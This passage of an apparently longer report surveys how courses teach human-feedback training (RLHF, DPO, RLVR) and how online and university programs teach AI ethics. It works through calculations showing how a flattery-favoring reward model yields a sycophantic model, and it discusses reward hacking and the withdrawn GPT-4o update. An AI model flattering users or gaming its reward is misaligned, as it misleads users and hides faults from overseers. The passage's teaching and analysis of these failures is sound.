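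The textbook puts this story before the formulas and tells impatient readers they can skip the formulas. If an instructor assigned only the calculation, students would be able to compute a weight of 5 for group B but might not think to check whether the data includes group B at all.

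## Human-feedback training in language-processing courses

Courses in natural language processing teach two methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) then trains it on people's comparisons of its outputs. AI companies use both methods to make models more useful and to stop them from giving harmful answers. In 2025 and 2026, most instructors presented the methods as ways to make a model useful. Those who used the word "alignment" usually meant following instructions. Few courses visibly graded students on what can go wrong with these methods.

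### Training on examples

A language model first learns to predict the next word of web text, so it may continue a request instead of carrying it out. In an example from Berkeley (2026), a user who wanted a Chinese translation from such a model had to write the request as part of a document, such as a list of English sentences followed by their translations.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, removes the need for this trick. Developers collect pairs of an instruction x and a good response y, then adjust the model to lower −log p(y | x). This is the same loss used to train an X-ray classifier, summed over every word of the response. In *Post-training*, a lecture for Stanford's CS224N, Yang (2026) described one dataset with more than 1,600 tasks and 3 million examples. Only 52,000 examples were needed to train the Alpaca model.

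Yang also explained why examples are not enough. Good responses are expensive to write, and a request such as a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper has no single right answer. The loss also penalizes all wrong words equally. If the example describes *Avatar* as a fantasy show, a model that writes "adventure" gets the same penalty as one that writes "musical", although "adventure" is much closer.

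### Learning a reward from comparisons

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, but people give inconsistent scores. In Yang's example, a summary of a news story about a small earthquake wrongly reported "massive damage". One rater might give the summary 4.1 out of 10 and another 6.6. Developers therefore show raters two answers and ask which is better.

They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. It usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a word. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a difference in reward into a probability:

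P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answers A and B the same score, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Training lowers −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

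A gap in reward scores can therefore reflect disagreement among raters. If 73% of raters prefer A and 27% prefer B, the best fit is for the reward model to score A higher by 1. Such splits are common. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that pairs of raters disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

### Maximizing the reward with a penalty

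In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the instruction-tuned model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Yang showed students:

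π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and A scores 1 point higher. After training, the odds for A are e^(1/β) to 1. With β = 0.5, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives A 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, they are about 22,000 to 1, so the model gives A over 99.99% of the time.

With β = 1, the model would give A 73% of the time, which is the share of raters who preferred it. Any lower β exaggerates the majority's view. On a question of taste or politics, a model trained with β = 0.1 would almost never give the answer that 27% of raters preferred.

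Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each x

The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Developers can therefore train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without having it generate new ones during training. Yang told students that almost all open-source language models now use direct preference optimization (DPO).

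DPO has the same weakness as RLHF, because fitting a 73% preference exactly at β = 0.1 means shifting the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) recommends this β as a starting point. In practice, developers usually stop training well before the model reaches the optimum, so the shift is smaller.

### When the reward model favors flattery

Language models often flatter people or agree with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a more accurate one 55% of the time. The reward model fits this with a gap of only 0.2 between the two answers' rewards. If the original model flattered people half the time, training at β = 0.1 makes it do so 88% of the time. With a gap of 1, it would hardly ever give the accurate answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not help,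 because the reward model already reproduces their choices.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

An error in the reward model can be hard to notice because training also fixes real faults. Suppose a model gives unhelpful answers 60% of the time, accurate ones 38% and flattering ones 2%. The reward model correctly scores unhelpful answers 0 and accurate ones 2, but it scores flattering answers 3 when their true value is 1.

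| Penalty weight β | Flattering answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 11% | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The model mostly replaces unhelpful answers with accurate ones when the penalty is heavy, but it replaces accurate answers with flattering ones when the penalty is light. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would choose the last row.

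Nathan Lambert, who teaches an online course on RLHF, describes the usual pattern of reward over-optimization as a training reward that keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. He calls it a measurement problem rather than a failure to generalize, since the model does get better at what the reward model measures. Typical signs are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

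### The purpose that instructors gave

Several instructors present post-training, meaning all the training that follows the initial stage of next-word prediction, primarily as a way to make models useful. *Language Model Post-Training*, Ivison's (2026) slides for a University of Washington course, uses the subtitle "How to make these things actually useful". *Post Training or Aligning LLMs*, 2024 notes from Northeastern University, describes the purpose of post-training as making models useful, "or if you're fancy alignment". At Boston University, Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, define it as aligning a model to be more helpful or better at following instructions.

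Yang used the word "alignment" in a similar way. An early slide quoted Ouyang and colleagues' point that language models are not aligned with what users intend. The example was a model that responded to a request with irrelevant text. This is an alignment failure in the usual sense, but any user would notice it immediately.

Another University of Washington course came closer to a safety argument. Its slides explained that misaligned responses can cause harm and that training on more text does not solve the problem, so developers need RLHF. But the course did not cover reinforcement learning in any detail, so students did not learn enough about RLHF to see how it might fail.

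### From "alignment" to "post-training"

Session titles also show how instructors classify the material. The table includes Carnegie Mellon's graduate course *Advanced Natural Language Processing* (2026) and *Large Language Models* (2026), a lecture in Princeton's general language course. It also includes a University of Chicago course; O'Connor's *Instructions and Alignment (II)* (2025), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst; and the University of Washington's *NLP and LMs* (2026), the course that used Ivison's slides. Stanford's CS336, in which students build a language model from scratch, appears twice.

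| Course | Term | Title of the session |
|---|---|---|
| CS336, Stanford (2025) | Spring 2025 | Alignment - SFT/RLHF |
| CS 685, O'Connor | Fall 2025 | Instructions and Alignment (II) |
| CS224N, Stanford | Winter 2026 | Post-training (RLHF, SFT, DPO) |
| Language course, University of Chicago | Winter 2026 | Post-training |
| COS 484, Princeton | Spring 2026 | Large Language Models: from pre-training to post-training |
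| 11-711, CMU | Spring 2026 | Reinforcement Learning II: Applications |
| CS336, Stanford | Spring 2026 | Mid/post-training (SFT/RLHF) |
| CSED 503, University of Washington | Spring 2026 | Posttraining; Alignment |

CS336 provides the only direct evidence of a change, because the same two instructors taught it in both years. In 2025 they labeled three sessions "Alignment". In 2026 they called the first two "post-training" and the third "Alignment - multimodality". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text, so the instructors kept the word only in the title least obviously connected with safety. The other rows come from different universities, so they cannot show a trend.

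Some instructors taught safety separately. Chicago held a session called "Alignment and Safety" two weeks after the one on post-training, and Washington scheduled "Evaluation; LLM Safety" also two weeks later. CS224N's session on risks came four weeks after Yang's lecture. A separate session gives safety more time, but by then students may have stopped thinking about the reward formula that explains some of the failures.

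### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A math answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Zhang, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (RLVR)*, says RLHF is for alignment, meaning helpfulness and safety, and RLVR is for reasoning.

In the coursework for Stanford's CS336, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has taken priority over human feedback. All required work in *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) involves competition math. Students test a small model, train it on a stronger model's written reasoning, then improve it with two methods that reward correct answers. Human preferences appear only in the optional supplement, which was still the case in 2026. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapted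 the assignment without the supplement, which suits a course about reasoning but leaves the reused material without its safety content.

Other courses teach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) alongside human feedback. CMU assigned two main readings for its session on applications of reinforcement learning, the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on human feedback and the report on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason with verifiable rewards. CS224N had one lecture on post-training and two on reasoning.

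Math, like adversarial examples, suits homework because a program can check the result. Math also needs a smaller model. The required CS336 assignment uses one with 1.5 billion parameters, while the supplement uses one with 8 billion. Instruction tuning alone takes about 24 hours on a high-end chip, which would have cost roughly $50 to $70 at the lowest prices on the 2025 course page.

A reward computed by a checking program can still be wrong. Before training their model, CS336 students examine at least ten outputs that failed the format check and decide whether the model or the checker was at fault. They do the same for outputs with the right format but a wrong answer. This is a graded exercise in finding errors in a reward, although the assignment presents it as evaluation. An instructor could extend it by asking what a model would learn from each of the checker's errors.

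Students who learn only RLVR may also miss the purpose of the penalty. Lambert lists several recent models and methods that dropped it when training on checkable answers, including GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement. Others, such as DeepSeek-R1, kept it. Dropping the penalty is reasonable if the checker is almost always right, but if a reward model favors flattery, the penalty is the main limit on how flattering the trained model becomes.

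### Which failures the courses taught

Yang planned to spend 5 of the lecture's 75 minutes on the limitations of reward models, compared with 25 on DPO. In the slides, Yang introduced reward hacking with OpenAI's boat-racing example, then explained that chatbots earn reward for answers that seem authoritative and helpful, whether or not they are true, and included a chart of reward over-optimization. The slides never mention sycophancy by name, but a student could infer it from the point about answers that merely seem helpful.

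Yang spent another five minutes on the raters, noting that many are low-paid workers overseas and that their biases can enter the model. One slide described a test of a reward model on the sentence "I am from {country}", with different countries filled in, to show that training on preferences can have unintended effects. The scores should not differ, since no country is a better answer than another.

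The CS336 supplement has students find such problems themselves. They read six pairs of answers from Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset and decide whether they agree with the raters' choices. Anthropic deliberately let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Students also try to get their model to help with three harmful tasks. After DPO training, they measure how safe the model's answers are and whether it has become worse at math and general knowledge, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax.

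Berkeley's slides include a case of reward hacking and explain how the penalty limits it. A 2025 University of Toronto lecture used a diagram from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper and colleagues. The diagram sorts the difficulties by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the final policy. Liu's *Post-Training, RLHF, and DPO*, notes on a guest lecture for Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, lists verbose and deferential answers among the method's failures. The lecturer, Archit Sharma, was one of the inventors of DPO.

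### What students had to do for a grade

Of these courses, CS336 has the most thorough safety exercises, but they are in a supplement that the handout describes as "entirely optional", even though its questions carry point values. The required assignment has "alignment" in its title, but students can complete it without reading any human preference data.

In CS224N, graded work on human feedback was most likely to appear in the fourth assignment or in a project on a topic the student chose. The course has no exam, and students received the third assignment a week before Yang's lecture. The standard final project was to build a small version of GPT-2, a model that predates RLHF chatbots.

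CMU could test students on the material twice, in a quiz nine days after the session and in an April exam worth 20% of the grade. The quiz could cover the main readings as well as the lecture. Quizzes together count for 15% of the grade, but each student's lowest score is dropped, so one bad result on RLHF might not affect the grade. Chicago also held a final exam after both its post-training and safety sessions.

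A final project can require students to examine where human-feedback training fails. Students who choose Ohio State University's *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) take a model with about a billion parameters through instruction tuning and preference or reward training. They must then analyze "where alignment helps, where it hurts, and why", so showing that the reward went up is not enough to complete the project.

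### Whether to call it alignment

RLHF is alignment work, since developers use it to make models follow people's intentions and refuse harmful requests. A model trained only to predict text does neither reliably. UC San Diego's safety elective presents the same methods as alignment techniques that also improve reasoning and instruction-following. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF as a safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it was hard to work on more difficult alignment problems without first building a basic solution. An instructor who calls RLHF a product feature omits the safety reasons many of its developers had for working on it.

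Critics can accept all of this and still object to the name. The method trains a model to produce what raters prefer, which matches what people want only if the raters can judge the answer. In Yang's earthquake example, a rater who had read the article would reject the summary that reported massive damage, but one who had not might choose it because it was more dramatic. The same problem arises with a long proof or a large program that no rater has time to check. The penalty does not solve this, because it only limits how far the model moves toward the raters' mistakes.

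The name also obscures whose preferences count. A single reward model applies one ranking of answers even when people disagree, and with a low penalty weight, that ranking almost entirely determines the trained model's answers. An answer may also satisfy both users and raters but harm somebody else, a problem Hu's students considered in Stanford's value alignment module.

The term "post-training" has the advantage of not implying that the model is now aligned. But it describes only when the training happens, so it gives students no reason to ask what the training was meant to achieve. Whichever term a course uses, students need to learn what RLHF improves and which errors it can make worse.

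### What a lecture would need to teach both

Such a lecture would cover the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula and the penalty, and show a real improvement, such as a model that starts following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. It would then show a case where the raters are wrong and the same calculation makes the model worse. Yang's lecture already includes the formula for the best policy as a step toward DPO, so working through the flattery example would take only a few more minutes.

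Students should also see the reward model's score next to an independent measure of quality, as in the table with three kinds of answer. The lecturer would distinguish raters who make mistakes from raters whose tastes differ, because better instructions can reduce mistakes but don't determine whose taste the model should follow. The lecturer would end with a task that raters cannot judge and say plainly that RLHF does not solve this problem.

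An instructor could assess this with one short question. In the question, raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 55% of the time, and the original model gives each half the time. Students calculate how often the trained model flatters at β = 0.1, explain why more comparisons from the same raters would not help, and suggest a measurement that would reveal the problem. A good answer to the last part would be to have experts check a sample of answers for accuracy without seeing the reward model's scores.

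## Ethics and safety lessons in online deep learning courses

Many practitioners learn deep learning from free or cheap online courses. Most of these courses include some ethics or safety content, but learners can usually finish the course without it. The best-documented case is *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, from the teaching group fast.ai, which included a full lesson on data ethics in 2020 and made it a bonus lesson in 2022.

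### Where fast.ai put its ethics lesson

Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded fast.ai in 2016. Howard (2022), in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*, wrote that hundreds of thousands of students had taken earlier editions and that viewers had watched fast.ai's videos more than 6 million times. The current home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, gives the same figures but does not break them down by lesson. Six million views would equal 750,000 complete viewings of an eight-lesson course, so there are far fewer learners than views.

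| Edition | Place of ethics in the course |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Part of lesson 13, with image enhancement |
| 2019 | End of lesson 6 of 7 |
| 2020 | All of lesson 5 of 8 |
| 2022 | Bonus lesson, using the 2020 recording |

The 2019 lesson covered ethics only after several training techniques and convolutions, the core operation in most image classifiers at the time. Even so, Howard (2019) reported in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019* that many students called ethics the most interesting and surprising part of the course.

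Thomas taught the full lesson to a live class in April 2020. In a forum post that day, Thomas (2020) wrote that it was week 4 of the live class but would be lesson 5 online. A student asked whether the class would finish chapter 4 of the accompanying book, so moving the lesson later may have spared online learners an interruption to that chapter.

The book *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* (Howard and Gugger, 2020) covers ethics earlier, in chapter 3, straight after the chapter on putting a model into use.

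### Why it came early in the book

The ethics chapter's position is only partly explained. According to the 2020 course site, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, the first three chapters were written so that executives and product managers could follow them by skipping the code. The ethics chapter was therefore meant for people who decide how to use a model as well as those who build one. It also comes just after readers have learned to put a model online, when their mistakes can first affect other people, although this is not given as a reason.

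In *Data Ethics*, a draft of the chapter written with Howard, Thomas (2020) answers the objection that a data scientist's only job is to build the most predictive model. Thomas argues that the managers, judges and doctors who later use the model will not understand the choices behind it, let alone be able to change them. For example, Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers should have changed the default settings, but it was not telling police departments to do so.

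### What Thomas taught

*Ethics for Data Science*, a lecture by Thomas lasting just over two hours, opens with three cases for viewers who might watch only five minutes. YouTube's recommendations promoted conspiracy theories. A software bug in Arkansas cut healthcare for people with cerebral palsy or diabetes, who had no way to appeal. Google searches for traditionally African American names brought up advertisements implying that the person had a criminal record.

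The YouTube case is a feedback loop, in which a model's output affects the data it later learns from. The draft chapter gives another example from Meetup, a site for organizing events, where men showed more interest than women in technology events. Suppose 40% of men and 30% of women join such an event when the site recommends it, and the site divides each round of recommendations in proportion to the previous round's joins. The ratio of men to women among the people who get recommendations then grows by a factor of 4/3 each round:

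(4/3)ⁿ to 1 after n rounds

If the recommendations start evenly split, women receive 19% of them after five rounds and 5% after ten, though they are still three-quarters as likely as men to join. Meetup's engineers avoided this by leaving gender out of that part of the model.

A feedback loop can also form without any users. Aurélien Géron, who had led YouTube's video classification team, said the team used a video's channel to work out its topic and a channel's videos to work out the channel's topic. A cooking video that named the camera used to film it might be misclassified as photography. The error could then spread to the channel and from there to its other videos. The remedy was to classify the videos a second time without the channel information and use only those results to classify the channel.

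Much of the lecture covers ethics, including privacy, disinformation, bias and the shortage of women in machine learning. Thomas argued that companies respond to penalties more than to warnings. People had warned Facebook from 2013 to 2015 that its platform was spreading hate speech in Myanmar, yet Thomas believed the company had only four contractors who spoke Burmese in 2015. When Germany threatened fines of up to about 50 million euros for hate speech, Facebook hired 1,200 people in under a year.

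Some of the material is safety content under another name. Two of the examples are cases of specification gaming: hospitals in England with a target for emergency waiting times left patients in ambulances, where the wait did not count, and essay-grading software gave high marks to gibberish full of sophisticated words. Thomas also described New York police using face recognition on children as young as 11, although developers had built it almost entirely for adults and its error rates were higher for children. This is a case of distribution shift, which Thomas presented as a failure of accountability.

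*11 Short Videos About AI Ethics* (Thomas, 2021) divides a lecture into clips, most of them 6 to 13 minutes long. The summaries cover metrics, bias and regulation. Alignment was not one of the lecture's main topics, and the summaries do not mention it or adversarial examples.

### From lesson to bonus

In his 2022 announcement, Howard says the rewritten course has nine lessons of about 90 minutes, but he describes only eight, none of them about ethics. The ninth is presumably *Bonus*, the course site's data ethics lesson, which uses Thomas's 2020 recording. In 2020, the list of what learners would know by the end included how to think about the ethical implications of their work. The current list omits this but keeps most of the technical items. The home page still quotes Peter Norvig's praise for the book's coverage of data ethics.

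Howard gave no reason for the change. The announcement names him as the only teacher of the new edition, so keeping Thomas's recording may have been easier than making a new lesson. Still, the old recording could have kept its number and its place between two technical lessons instead of becoming a bonus.

fast.ai had meanwhile published more ethics teaching outside the main course. Thomas (2020), in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course, is essential for all working*, in technology, announced six lessons with no prerequisites, released in the same week as the 2020 deep learning course. Someone interested in ethics could therefore find far more of it than in 2019, while someone who followed only the numbered lessons in 2022 would find no lesson on it.

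The lecture is also out of date. It predates ChatGPT, so it cannot cover the failures of chatbots trained on human feedback. Howard has since turned to a new course, *How To Solve It With Code*, which he announced in *A New Chapter for fast.ai* (Howard, 2024). The deep learning home page still presents the 2022 edition.

### DeepLearning.AI

DeepLearning.AI, which Andrew Ng founded, offers its specializations (series of related courses) through Coursera. Learners earn a certificate by passing the graded quizzes and programming assignments, so they can skip ungraded videos. The *Machine Learning Specialization*, launched with Stanford in 2022, has two videos of about ten minutes each, one on fairness, bias and ethics and the other on the ethical use of recommender systems.

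The company's *Deep Learning Specialization* includes some safety content in its required technical material. In a course on managing projects, Ng compares two programs that find cat pictures. Program A has an error rate of 3% but sometimes shows users pornographic images, while program B has an error rate of 5% and never does. Ng solves this by counting each pornographic image as, say, ten errors. Suppose A makes 30 errors on 1,000 images and five of them are pornographic. Its weighted total is 25 + 5 × 10 = 75, compared with 50 for B, so B now has the better score.

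This lesson is about a misspecified objective, though Ng teaches it as choosing a metric. The same course covers distribution shift and includes a graded quiz about a self-driving car whose developers train a model mostly on internet photos but need it to work on images from the car's own camera. A learner could therefore earn the certificate without studying much ethics but would have to answer questions about distribution shift.

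DeepLearning.AI teaches alignment mainly in newer courses on language models. *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, made with Amazon Web Services in 2023, covers RLHF and reward hacking in the last of its three weeks. Learners take a quiz on the week's material and train a model to write less toxic summaries. A separate short video covers responsible AI. By late 2025 the company also offered a course on post-training, so it could add alignment material without revising its older specializations.

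### Hugging Face and MIT 6.S191

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, includes a page called "Bias and limitations" in the first chapter of its free course on language models. The page takes a few minutes to read. Learners use a model to complete a sentence about a man's job and the same sentence about a woman's. The completions include "lawyer" and "doctor" for the man, and "nurse" and "maid" for the woman. A quiz then asks where such bias can come from. One correct answer is the metric, because training optimizes a model for whatever metric its developers chose, even a biased one.

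Hugging Face's deep reinforcement learning course covers RLHF in a bonus unit. Learners could earn a certificate without opening that unit, by completing 80% of the assignments.

MIT's 6.S191 is a short January course that Alexander Amini and Ava Amini publish online each year. For several years, one of its three labs has covered bias in face detection. Students train a detector and compare its accuracy across skin tones and genders. They then retrain it with a method that learns facial features from unlabeled images, estimates how common each combination of features is, and samples faces with rare combinations more often during training. The method cannot help with kinds of faces that are missing from the data.

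The MIT course also covers adversarial examples in a lecture on the limitations of deep learning. Online learners receive no grade for the lab. MIT's own students have earned credit for a project pitch or a paper review, so they could pass without doing the lab.

Some online ethics lectures include alignment. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Lecture 9*, from a course on building AI products, makes alignment one of its three themes, along with trade-offs and humility. The 2021 version applies alignment to a program that screens job applicants. Its developers could train it to predict past hiring decisions or later job performance. Training it on past decisions copies the recruiters' judgment, including any prejudice, so this familiar fairness problem is also a question of which objective to choose.

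### What the online format changes

An online instructor can add or remove a lesson for a huge audience without asking a curriculum committee. University instructors often have similar freedom over individual lectures, as the changes to Stanford's introductory course show, but their decisions affect far fewer students. Recorded lessons also remain available longer than live lectures. fast.ai's 2020 course site is still online, so learners who know about it can choose the edition with a numbered ethics lesson.

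fast.ai, DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face and MIT do not appear to have published completion figures for their ethics lessons, and no researcher seems to have measured them. The available evidence is anecdotal. A blogger working through the fast.ai book in 2020 called ethics the chapter that most people pass over. Notes by Lex's *Deep Learning for Coders (2020)* lists notes for seven of the eight lessons, with "Lesson 5 missing", but someone can watch a lecture without taking notes. Howard's report of enthusiastic students is no better as evidence, because it came from people who had watched the lesson and chose to comment.

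Research on online courses suggests that an ethics lesson will reach fewer learners if it comes late in the course. *The MOOC Pivot* (Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that about 3% of all participants in MIT's and Harvard's online courses completed them in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for the certificate track. If a course loses 20% of its remaining learners after each lesson, 64% reach lesson 3, 41% reach lesson 5 and 17% reach lesson 9. Calling the lesson a "bonus" probably reduces the number further, because learners then know they can finish the course without it.

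Grading could make ethics harder to skip in a course with a certificate, but fast.ai's home page mentions no certificate. Putting the material inside a coding exercise that learners already want to do is more promising there. In the 2019 edition, Howard had learners build a classifier that distinguishes teddy bears from grizzly bears and put it online. An instructor could ask them to test it on a photo of a dog, which a model with only those two labels must misclassify, and then to change the program so that it can return neither label.

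## Embedded ethics programs at Harvard, Toronto, Stanford and Northeastern

In an embedded ethics program, a philosopher joins a computer science course for a class or two and teaches an ethical problem that arises from the course's technical material. Harvard started its program in 2017, and Toronto, Stanford and Northeastern have built their own versions. Surveys at Toronto and Northeastern suggest that students leave more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with ethical issues, but the researchers did not test whether students deal with them better. A few modules, most of them at Stanford, cover alignment.

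### How Harvard's modules work

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, founded Harvard's Embedded EthiCS after strong student demand for two electives that combined computing with ethics. Grosz and colleagues write in *Embedded EthiCS* (2019) that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once they began a technical design task. The founders therefore wanted students to practice ethical reasoning in the courses where they learn to build systems.

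Before the semester starts, the course's instructor and a philosopher choose a topic that arises from the syllabus. The philosopher, usually a postdoc or an advanced doctoral student, learns the technical material the topic requires, leads one or two classes and writes an assignment. Either the philosopher, the course's teaching assistants or other students grade the assignment.

The ethics topic in the pilot's introductory machine learning course was discrimination. The philosopher presented theories of when discrimination is wrong, then a hiring procedure that had a sound business reason but whose results correlated with applicants' race. Students also learned that some mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with each other, and they discussed COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will reoffend.

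Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. The program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people who will not reoffend. In the second group it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 80 people who will not reoffend. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program of this kind can equalize all three percentages. For the assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm to reduce unequal outcomes and defended their choices.

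A module in the programming languages course came closer to safety. Students had just learned to verify that a program meets its specification. The module then covered what a specification should contain for the program to behave in a morally acceptable way. A program can meet its specification and still cause harm because the specification left something out, much as an agent can maximize a faulty reward.

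### Staffing, scale and cost

One doctoral student wrote the first four modules in spring 2017. Two doctoral students added ten more courses the following year, so the pilot covered 14 courses, in areas from networks to user interface design. About 2,750 students had enrolled in courses with modules by October 2020, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020). Grosz counted 9,500 students, 47 distinct courses and 125 modules by spring 2023, with 11 or 12 courses taking part each semester (keynote slides, Stanford HAI, 2023).

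The main resource these programs need is philosophers' time. Grosz and colleagues estimated that a module takes about three hours of the computer science instructor's time, while a philosopher who prepares and teaches three or four modules works 14 to 20 hours a week. Over a 14-week semester, that is 50 to 90 hours per module. Reusing an old module should take less time, and Harvard keeps a public collection of modules for this purpose.

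Harvard could not staff the program with only its philosophy doctoral students, because the philosophy department needs them for its own courses. By October 2023 the teaching staff consisted of one faculty member and a group of postdocs.

### What Toronto, Northeastern and Stanford do differently

Toronto's program, the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, relies more on faculty. Computer scientists and philosophers design and teach each module together, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. A module typically includes two hours of class, a video or quiz beforehand, and graded work. In a database course, for example, students learn how a system deletes data and then discuss when a company should agree to a user's deletion request.

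The University of Toronto's program began in 2020 as a two-year pilot and reached 400 students in its first year. It now has more than 10,000 enrollments a year, about 9,000 of them in computer science, though a student who takes several modules counts more than once. According to the program's *About Us* page, by 2025 a typical computer science student would take at least one module in each of the degree's four years. Harvard's figures do not show how many modules a typical student takes.

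Northeastern has no doctoral program in philosophy, so it has no philosophy doctoral students to teach or grade. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani et al., 2022) describes how the university staffed its modules instead. In fall 2021, two permanent teaching faculty with joint appointments in philosophy and computer science ran modules in seven sections of five courses, which took up the equivalent of one course in their teaching loads. Computer science teaching assistants graded the assignments using rubrics the philosophers wrote.

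Northeastern's modules teach a method called values analysis. Students list the people a system affects, identify where those people's interests conflict, and look for ways to reduce the conflict. In the AI course, one class covered how self-driving cars should handle unavoidable collisions, and another covered bias in automated decisions. Students then spent about an hour analyzing an application such as autonomous weapons or care robots, including the worst that could happen if many people used it.

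Stanford puts more of the material into assignments. It lists ethics content for 12 courses, from first-year programming to reinforcement learning. In one AI assignment, students schedule hospital residents' hours as a constraint satisfaction problem. When no schedule meets every constraint, they must decide which one to drop and consider whether that is fair to the residents.

In another assignment, a Markov decision process represents a coastal city that can spend money on flood defenses or save it. Students solve the problem with different time horizons and discount factors. A flood 50 years away counts for 61% of its full cost at a yearly discount factor of 0.99 but only 8% at 0.95, so the choice of discount factor can determine whether the city builds defenses. Students then evaluate their choices using five ethical positions on how much future generations' well-being matters.

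Stanford's introductory systems course uses accidents caused by software faults as case studies. After students learn about integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program has reserved for it, they study the failed launch of an Ariane 5 rocket. The last lab covers the Therac-25, a medical device that gave patients lethal doses of radiation because of a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which events happen. Both cases connect a fault that students have just studied with the harm it caused, though neither involves AI.

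### Toronto's controlled study

In winter 2021 Diane Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues at Toronto tested two modules in a second programming course. Both were about contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which involves a trade-off between privacy and public health. Students argued from the viewpoint of an assigned group, such as health professionals, and did a short writing task worth 1% of their grade.

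The researchers compared 217 of these students with 624 in another second programming course without modules. Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, with a maximum total score of 42. According to *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a summary of the study, the average score rose from 28.14 to 32.39 among students with modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 in the other group.

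The difference at the end was 4.18 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial for two short modules. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the modules scored higher than about 73% of students who had not.

The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random. The group without modules had more women (38% against 24%) and more students whose parents had not attended university (15% against 6%). These differences probably explain little of the result, since the groups started with nearly equal scores. The students also rated themselves, which is a more serious problem because two classes on ethics may make someone feel more confident without making them better at noticing ethical problems.

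### Whether more modules help

Grosz and colleagues expected modules across the curriculum to have a "compounding effect", each reinforcing the others. But in Toronto's second study, Horton, Liu, McIlraith and Wang (2023) examined students who had taken modules in several courses and concluded that "more is not necessarily better". In their abstract, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, they suggest that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes and confidence.

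This is useful to a department with little money, but it applies only to attitudes and confidence. A student who is already confident after two modules has little reason to give a higher rating after a third, even if the third teaches something new. For example, a class on adversarial examples might raise students' reported interest in safety as high as it will go, but they would still need another class to learn about reward hacking.

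The 2024 study, by Horton, Liu and colleagues, followed students into work placements. The researchers found signs that the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and helped them recognize and deal with ethical issues at work, but wrote that these effects needed further study. In the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*, Horton says the benefits appeared after modules in just one or two courses.

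Some students described specific actions. One handled personal data more carefully after realizing that the employer might not have collected it ethically, and another paid out of pocket to add accessibility features. These examples are better evidence of changed behavior than a confidence score. But the program chose which ones to publish, and a survey cannot measure how many problems students failed to notice.

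### Northeastern's before-and-after study

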